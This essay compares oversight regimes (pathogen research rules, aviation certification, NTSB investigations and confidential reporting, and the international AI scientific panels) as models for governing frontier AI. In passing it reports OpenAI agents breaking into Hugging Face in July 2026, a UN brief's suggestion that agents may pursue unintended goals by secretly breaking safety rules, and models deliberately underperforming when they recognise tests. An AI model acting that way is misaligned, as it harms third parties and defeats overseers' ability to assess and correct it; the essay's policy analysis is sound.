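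Under another test, from the American pathogen policy, a project "has the potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Experts could apply this to AI by looking at a developer's previous model. But OpenAI has already rated one model "Critical" for cybersecurity, so experts would probably expect dangerous hacking abilities from almost any larger successor. The test would then flag nearly every frontier training run and couldn't help a regulator choose between them.

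Reviewers could still ask, as the Asilomar participants did, how much containment each experiment needs. Before a run starts, they can check who has access to the model, whether the test machines can reach the internet, and how well the company protects the finished model from theft. They can also agree on points at which the developer will pause training to test the model, and on thresholds above which it will need stricter containment. A partly trained model may do worse on these tests than the finished one, so the thresholds would need a safety margin.

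The pathogen policy also requires a researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research to halt it immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would not require anyone to predict a model's abilities before training. It would depend on frequent tests and on the company's willingness to stop an expensive training run, so outside evaluators would need to see the test results as soon as the company did.

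Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes oversight that happens mostly after release. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a safety case covering national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and require changes across the industry. This regime would begin to supply the kind of accident record that Gryphon's analysts lacked, but on its own it would come too late for a model that causes harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write a safety case for internal use too.

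Enforcement would also have to work differently for AI, because frontier developers rely on private money. The NIH can make scientists follow its rules because it pays for much of their research, and its reach over private laboratories is limited. Belfield suggests controlling access to advanced chips instead, so that only companies that accept oversight could assemble enough of them for a frontier training run. The US pathogen policy has a related gap, since it does not ban purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. The ordinary rules apply if someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory, but by then the design exists and others may be able to copy it.

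## Aviation: certification, investigation and confidential reporting

Aviation has much better records of its accidents than laboratory biology does, because governments have investigated crashes since the 1920s and have collected reports of near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) since the 1970s. US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification, investigation and confidential reporting are separate systems that all contributed to this safety record, and each has its own rules about who sees the evidence.

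| | Certification | Investigation | Confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before an aircraft enters service | After an accident | After a mistake or near miss |
| Who sees the full evidence | Manufacturer and regulator | Investigators, and in part the companies involved | The body that receives the report |
| What the public sees | The rules and the decision | Most of the factual evidence, and the conclusions | Reports without names, or nothing |
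| Power to force a change | Yes | No | No |

### The one-in-a-billion target

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the design is safe. This process is called certification. The manufacturer's engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade the effects of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

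Regulators derived the figure from old accident records. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. New designs were supposed to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. The hundred was a round number, and nobody asked passengers what risk they would accept.

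No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear engineers do with event trees and fault trees.

Suppose that a hypothetical aircraft needs a working flight computer to stay in the air, and that each computer fails once in 100,000 hours.

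| Arrangement | Loss of all computers | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | Once in 100,000 hours | 10,000 times too often |
| Two, with tests of both before every one-hour flight | Once in 10 billion hours | 10 times better than necessary |
| Two, with a test of the backup only every 1,000 hours | Once in 20 million hours | 50 times too often |
| Two, with tests before every flight, but 1% of failures disable both | Once in 10 million hours | 100 times too often |

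In the third arrangement, the backup can fail without anyone noticing. On average it has run for 500 hours since its last test, so there is a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it. A second computer is therefore enough only if the two fail independently and someone quickly notices when either fails.

Grading the severity of a failure matters as much as calculating its probability. If engineers grade a failure as major rather than catastrophic, the rules allow it to happen about 10,000 times as often and allow a single faulty part to cause it. The grade depends partly on how engineers expect pilots to respond, and pilots' responses are much harder to measure than a computer's failure rate.

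Outsiders can rarely check these judgments. The FAA publishes its rules and invites comments on proposed changes, but the law generally treats the manufacturer's safety assessments as trade secrets because they describe its designs in detail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an older Boeing airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

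On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew lost control, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157 people.

Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but US accident investigators found in 2019 that the test had not included the many other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. If Boeing had used that grade, the rule against catastrophic single faults would have barred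 MCAS from relying on one sensor.

Boeing also left the regulator with outdated information about the software. MCAS at first worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but several FAA specialists did not know about the change. That year the FAA agreed to a Boeing pilot's request to leave MCAS out of the manual for airline crews. In a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft, but it told the FAA only after the first crash.

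Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

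The inquiries disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. The House committee blamed pressure at Boeing to cut costs and poor oversight by the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. But an advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020 as a sound system that needed improvement. On this evidence, the lack of information did more damage than the delegation. An FAA engineer who had only the old description of MCAS would probably have approved it too. Outside evaluators of an AI model can also be left with outdated information if the developer goes on training the model after they have tested it.

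In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts calculated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when the House committee released it. Airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators would have had good reason to object if they had seen it before the second crash.

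Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them, but the law gave the public no right to that information. The FAA published a summary of Boeing's repairs and took comments on it before the MAX flew again. But when Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the technical documents so that its own experts could check the repairs, the FAA withheld most of their contents as confidential business information. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023.

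More disclosure to the FAA does not help if the agency fails to act on the information it has. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon because four bolts were missing, a fault in production rather than in the certified design. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* blames Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers, and adds that FAA inspections had failed to make Boeing correct a recurring problem. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume some of the final checks on new MAX aircraft, which the agency had taken over in 2019.

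### How the NTSB investigates an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. It started in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. An accident may be partly the regulator's fault, so in 1974 Congress made the NTSB a separate agency, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Their independence became less secure in May 2025, when the president dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

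After a major accident, the NTSB sends a team to the site, usually for four to ten days, according to its *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024). The lead investigator sets up groups on subjects such as engines, weather and air traffic control. An NTSB employee runs each group, but many of the other members come from "parties" to the investigation, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the rest for their technical knowledge. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that nobody in a legal or litigation job may take part.

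The manufacturer's engineers therefore help examine the wreckage of their own aircraft. Participants sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information from the investigators. Each group's members also sign its notes, and a member who disagrees writes the objection in the notes. The parties may not release findings or speculate in public about the cause. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about the missing bolts in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation.

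*Title 49* of the U.S. Code lets the agency subpoena witnesses and evidence, and a federal court can order compliance and punish anyone who disobeys. METR and Redwood Research had no such power when they reviewed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The parties help to establish the facts, but only the NTSB's staff analyse them. Sometimes the agency holds a public hearing with witnesses under oath. It puts the factual reports in an online file called the docket on the first day of the hearing or, if there is no hearing, once the reports are ready. The parties can submit their own conclusions, which also go into the docket, so readers can compare the findings a manufacturer proposed with the NTSB's own. Trade secrets get some protection, but the law allows the NTSB to publish them if health and safety require it, normally after the owner has had a chance to comment.

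The members then debate the staff's draft in public and vote on the probable cause and the recommendations, usually 12 to 18 months after the accident. Under a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NTSB never officially closes an investigation, and anyone may submit relevant new evidence.

The NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation (Airways, *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*). The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days, so a refusal is at least on record. The agency reports that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. This is a high rate for advice, but it excludes open recommendations, and the NTSB itself decides which ones count as carried out. Ortega's AI incident regime, which is based partly on NTSB investigations,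 would make recommendations binding.

Because the NTSB writes no rules and issues no aircraft certificates, it has little reason to hide failures by those who do. A regulator that investigates a crash may have to admit that its own approval was a mistake.

Reliance on the parties is the weakest point of the system. The agency has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year in all kinds of transport. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, a work of investigative journalism, questions whether the agency can be independent with so much outside help. In the late 1990s the RAND Corporation, which the NTSB had asked to review its methods, warned that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest and suggested using more experts from universities and government laboratories. The ban on lawyers doesn't fully remove that conflict, because an engineer also knows what a finding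 could cost the company. The joint notes and published submissions make it harder to slant the evidence, though they would not reveal a fact that only the manufacturer knew and withheld.

### Investigation without blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American rules follow the same principle. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. Hart (2012), then the NTSB's vice-chairman, noted that courts cannot admit the final accident report as evidence. People injured in a crash can still sue and can use much of the investigation's factual material.

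The rule encourages people to speak openly, because a mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read every answer will say as little as possible. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, because investigators who have found a careless pilot may not ask why one careless act was enough to cause a crash. A finding of pilot error in the first MAX crash would have done little to prevent the second, since the faulty design would have stayed in service.

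The rule does not make investigators neutral. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happened leads the investigation, so the Ethiopian government, which owns Ethiopian Airlines, led the inquiry into the second MAX crash. Its final report in 2022 blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central, but thought the report had neglected the crew's actions. The NTSB also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, whereas the Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault. Annex 13 entitles the manufacturer's country to comment on a draft, and when Ethiopia left the current version of the NTSB's comments out of the report, the NTSB published them. Readers could then compare each side's reasons.

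### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The inquiry shows how large an open investigation can be. Its docket ran to more than 19,000 pages, according to NTSB chair Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*. The hearing took 33 hours over three days. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army.

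The NTSB addressed the most urgent danger before its final report. It found within weeks that the helicopter route passed too close to the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways. In March 2025 it made two urgent recommendations, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The members voted on the full findings two days before the first anniversary of the crash.

The FAA already had evidence of the danger. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites radar data showing that an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. That number equals 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights. Many of the encounters were probably legal, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of an airliner by sight. But in 85 of them the aircraft were less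 than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

One standard measure made Reagan National look safer than average. Airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is likely, and near the airport it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the device gives no such instructions below about 900 feet, to avoid sending an aircraft into the ground, so the measure left out conflicts with the helicopters, which crossed the landing path lower than that. The FAA's other comparisons between airports combined all the traffic at each one, which hid the problem with helicopters.

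The collision also shows how little the NTSB can do when others ignore its advice. Equipment that receives the position signals of nearby aircraft could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The NTSB had recommended such equipment since 2008, but the FAA had not required airlines to install it.

### How confidential reporting works

Few mistakes end in an accident, so accident investigators see only a small share of the dangers. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft encountered the same fault. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out some of the most alarming symptoms. Neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the fault had been.

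A similar gap led to the American system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning those at other airlines. The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over running the programme.

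Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. Senders give their names so that NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can follow up with questions. The analysts warn the responsible authority about anything urgent, remove names and other identifying details, and add a selection of the reports to a public database.

The sender also gets limited immunity. Federal rules forbid the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the person sent NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

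Immunity gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes. Suppose that a pilot has strayed from an assigned altitude, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the FAA will notice and suspend the pilot's licence for 30 days. If the pilot stays silent, the expected penalty is six days of suspension. If the FAA could use the report as evidence, reporting might lead to the full 30 days. With immunity, reporting removes the risk of suspension. The incentive is strongest for mistakes that the authorities might discover anyway, and weak for those that nobody else could know about.

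Denmark provides unusually clear evidence of this effect. Its air traffic controllers used to face punishment for mistakes they reported, and newspapers could obtain the reports. A 2001 law made the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. The number of reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year. Much of the increase came from minor events that controllers had never reported before, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also roughly tripled. Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the extra reports must have described mistakes that controllers would previously have kept quiet about.

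### What the reports missed in Washington

The NTSB compared several sources of data on encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National.

| Source | Period | Encounters | Per year | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 | Airlines, and a shared programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 | FAA, and the shared programme |
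| Controllers' compulsory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA, and the shared programme |
| Radar, within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 | FAA, and the shared programme |

The voluntary reports were no use for estimating how often aircraft came close to each other, because people choose whether to send them, but they were more useful for explaining why it happened. Reports sent to NASA from 2010 onwards described helicopters above their permitted height, controllers doing two jobs at once, and confusion on the approach to the runway involved in the crash, all of which the investigation later examined. In April 2024 an airline pilot who had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter suggested a better way to keep helicopters and airliners apart.

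Confidentiality also does little to help people whose managers don't want to hear bad news. A former specialist in the airport's control tower told the NTSB that managers had discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad, and that raising concerns had led to retaliation. Army crews could report near misses anonymously, but the Army's reporting system gave them no immunity. The system held no reports of near misses in the Washington area, although about half the helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened had exceeded the height limit at some point.

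### Does secrecy protect companies?

Airlines run their own reporting programmes alongside NASA's. Managers, union representatives and FAA officials review the reports together, and the law protects accepted ones from public disclosure. Since 2007 the airlines have also pooled this information with flight data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. More than 250 organisations were taking part by 2024. A contractor removes identifying details and lets members compare themselves with the rest of the industry.

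Critics object that these rules protect companies as well as pilots. Passengers cannot find out which airline has the most near misses. Even the NTSB has only limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, it may request information only about specific accidents involving US airlines. The programme's executive board must approve each request, and must also review and approve the information before the NTSB can publish it.

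NASA's handling of a pilot survey has given critics reason to worry. In the early 2000s, NASA paid for telephone interviews with about 24,000 pilots to find out how often they experienced dangerous events. Because the interviewers chose pilots at random, NASA could use the results to estimate rates, which it cannot do with voluntary reports. In 2007 it refused a journalist's request for the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. It released an edited version after protests in Congress. NASA could have published the totals without identifying any pilot.

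Airlines reply that they join these programmes voluntarily and would share less if competitors or lawyers could use the data against them. Congress partly accepted this argument and barred the NTSB from disclosing safety information volunteered outside an accident investigation if the board finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing more.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a person's name and the details that would reveal it, and much weaker for totals. The FAA could have published the number of close encounters near Reagan National without exposing any pilot, and that number might have alarmed people who could have changed the route. The larger failure, though, was that the FAA had the radar data but did not routinely count the encounters. If it had published the data, outsiders could have counted them.

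### The docket closure of May 2026

The NTSB publishes most of its evidence, but a federal law bars it from releasing audio from cockpit voice recorders. WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to a Delta Air Lines crash in 1988. The recorder had picked up the crew joking about flight attendants' love lives shortly before they took off without setting the wings correctly. The release of the recording embarrassed the pilots and the airline. The NTSB must still publish a written transcript of the relevant parts.

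In November 2025 a UPS cargo aircraft crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, killing 15 people. Investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording, made spectrograms (images of the frequencies in a sound) and put them in the public docket. In May 2026 Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about aviation, wrote on social media that the images might contain enough information to recreate the sound. One reader with no knowledge of audio did so in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. That reader kept the result private, but others posted theirs. KRDO reported that one clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight.

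The method wasn't new, and a skilled programmer could have done the same without AI. But AI made it quick and easy for people without that skill, so an image that had seemed harmless to publish now disclosed what the law protects. Other dockets might contain similar images. On 21 May, the NTSB announced that the whole docket system was temporarily unavailable, Ars Technica reported in *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026). The NTSB said in *Docket Status* that it was examining the scope of the problem and possible solutions.

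The NTSB had closed the public dockets for thousands of investigations to stop people recovering sound from a small number of images. Most of those investigations did not involve cockpit recordings. By 30 May it had restored most of the dockets, including the one for the UPS crash, but 41 were still under review. Homendy asked social media companies to remove the recordings, though the NTSB cannot recall copies that people have already saved.

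## International scientific panels on AI

The members of an international scientific panel usually read other researchers' published work, judge how far to trust it, and report what it shows as a whole. They run no tests of their own, whereas crash investigators can examine wreckage and compel witnesses to answer questions. Two bodies now assess AI through this kind of synthesis, the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations panel. The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, established in 1988.

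### What a synthesis can add

A synthesis can detect effects that single studies are too small to show. Suppose ten research teams each run the hypothetical trial of twenty novices described earlier, in which a model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. Each trial has about a one in seven chance of detecting the effect. The pooled trials include 100 novices with the model and 100 without it, which gives about a 95% chance of detecting the effect.

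Researchers can combine trials this way only if the trials are similar, and AI studies usually test different models on different tasks. A panel more often has to explain why studies disagree. For example, AI greatly helped novices with biology problems at a computer but gave them no clear advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial.

A synthesis also has the same gaps as the research it draws on. If nobody has studied a question, or a company has not shared its results, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing.

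### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 234 scientists' names on the first volume of its most recent assessment, published in 2021. That volume cites more than 14,000 papers. The IPCC produces a report in this order:

1. **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline, and the member governments amend and approve it. The governments therefore decide which questions the report will answer.
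2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects the authors.
3. **Drafting and review.** The authors write a first draft, and any expert may register to comment on it. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The 2021 volume received about 78,000.
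4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments then accept the full report without editing it.

Governments find it hard to disown findings they have approved. The 2021 summary calls it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet, and delegates from oil-exporting countries agreed to that word. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) adds that the process of reaching agreement is itself valuable, because the officials who take part also work on treaties and national policy.

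The IPCC is also slow, with a full cycle taking five to seven years according to Pouget and colleagues. Its consensus rule favours cautious wording. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the sentence would pass without objection only about 14% of the time. In 2014 governments edited one summary to remove figures showing how emissions had grown in richer and poorer groups of countries. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

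Governments can have a smaller role. The UN's scientific committee on radiation takes data from governments and lets them review drafts, but they do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety standards.

### Two bodies for AI

The British government commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A shorter "Key Update" on reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring them followed in October 2025, and the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

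The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed all of them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve for three years. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

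| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Choice of experts | Chair leads a team of writers; about 30 governments, the EU and the UN name advisers | Open call, then a list from the secretary-general and a vote of the General Assembly |
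| Funding | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Review | Government advisers, academics, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Wider consultation with outside experts planned after the preliminary report |
| Government role | Advisers comment and can record dissent, but the chair has the final say | No approval of findings |
| Speed | About one full edition a year, with updates between them | Preliminary report four months after the first meeting; next annual report due in May 2027 |

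Both bodies are much faster than the IPCC, mainly because no government has to approve the text. Governments can still object openly, as the Irish adviser to the 2024 interim report did in a short dissent calling its general tone too negative. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for the UN, in which an advisory council could review the panel's report and add footnotes. Readers can then see who disagrees, and the scientists don't have to weaken what they wrote.

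Publishing quickly has already been useful. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) describes a February 2026 summit session at which Bengio was asked what had changed since the first edition. He pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, use login credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Five months later, OpenAI's agents did all of these things when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An IPCC-style report begun in 2023 would probably still have been in draft.

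### What the UN panel found

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

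The report explains why such tests are becoming less informative. The answers may have been in a model's training data. A test also doesn't distinguish between models that all score almost full marks. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so they could deliberately do worse on a test of a dangerous ability. Agents are even harder to assess because existing methods don't work well for long tasks or for several interacting agents.

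Much of the report is about who benefits from AI. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Speakers of most of the world's 7,000 languages get little from current models. In Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also reports conflicting evidence on jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel draws no firm conclusion about overall employment.

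The panel's best-known warning is that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but the evidence may arrive too late for them to act on it. The International AI Safety Report had already called this the "evidence dilemma". The same problem divides the two sides in the dispute over waiting for evidence of marginal risk. The panel's mandate forbids it to recommend policies, so it describes the dilemma and leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough.

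The panel may also publish short briefs on urgent subjects. The first, United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), came out on 21 September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in it examines. It gives two possible explanations of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, which they may pursue by deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a reason for confidence.

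The panel was right to distinguish these readings, because better network security would deal with the first but perhaps not the second. But it published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so readers should treat its judgments as provisional.

### Rules, members and money

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that those countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They settled on a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should make its rules. In the IPCC, all member governments meet to decide how to choose evidence, handle conflicts of interest and approve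 reports. The AI panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply such rules themselves.

The lack of rules limits what readers can learn from the report. The panel's members declare "broad" agreement with it, and none has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted a particular finding. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel should publish its method, describe disagreements and state its confidence in each finding. The IPCC uses fixed terms for the last of these, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

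Tucker and colleagues also think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research. The report also has sections on health, education, jobs, children and culture, and a panel could reasonably put the worst outcomes first. But the panel didn't explain how it chose its priorities, so outsiders can't tell whether they reflect the evidence or its members' interests.

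Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that works on humanitarian and environmental uses of AI. Having some members with company experience is useful because most frontier research happens inside companies. But since the panel works by broad agreement, these four might get a sentence softened even though they could not outvote the other 36.

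In September 2026 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the companies it assesses. His article is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The UN's published rules require panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

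Under these rules, the public must rely on the UN's own checks. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of members' interests and no published amounts or conditions for the donations. The European Medicines Agency discloses more, putting each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

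A financial tie doesn't show whether a member is biased, or in which direction. Some early backers of AI companies were worried about the technology. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, led Anthropic's first large funding round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. A scientist funded by such a donor might have a reason to stress the dangers rather than play them down. Publishing the declarations would let critics on either side check members' ties for themselves.

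Bengio's several roles raise a related concern. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the research institute he founded. The first reason it gave was his "unique relationship" with the government as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that Bengio sits on the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads. Each arrangement may be proper by itself, but Kahl objects that nobody has shown that anyone checks how they fit together. Few people have Bengio's standing, so governments keep choosing him, and he now leads or co-leads both international assessments.

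### The Carnegie proposal

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues, a group brought together by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University, proposed dividing the work between two bodies. They thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once.

Under one proposal, the UN would run a slow, broad process modelled on the IPCC. Governments would help to write its reports, which would appear every few years and cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write a separate report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse its scope. This second report would need a permanent host outside the UN, and there were three candidates. The network of government AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD had long experience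 of producing annual reports, but its members were mostly rich countries. The International Science Council was more inclusive but had less secure funding.

The International AI Safety Report now roughly matches the second half of the proposal, except that it still depends on the British government. But the UN created a panel that is almost the opposite of what the group recommended. It works quickly, scientists lead it, and governments do not approve its work. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might weaken the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement.

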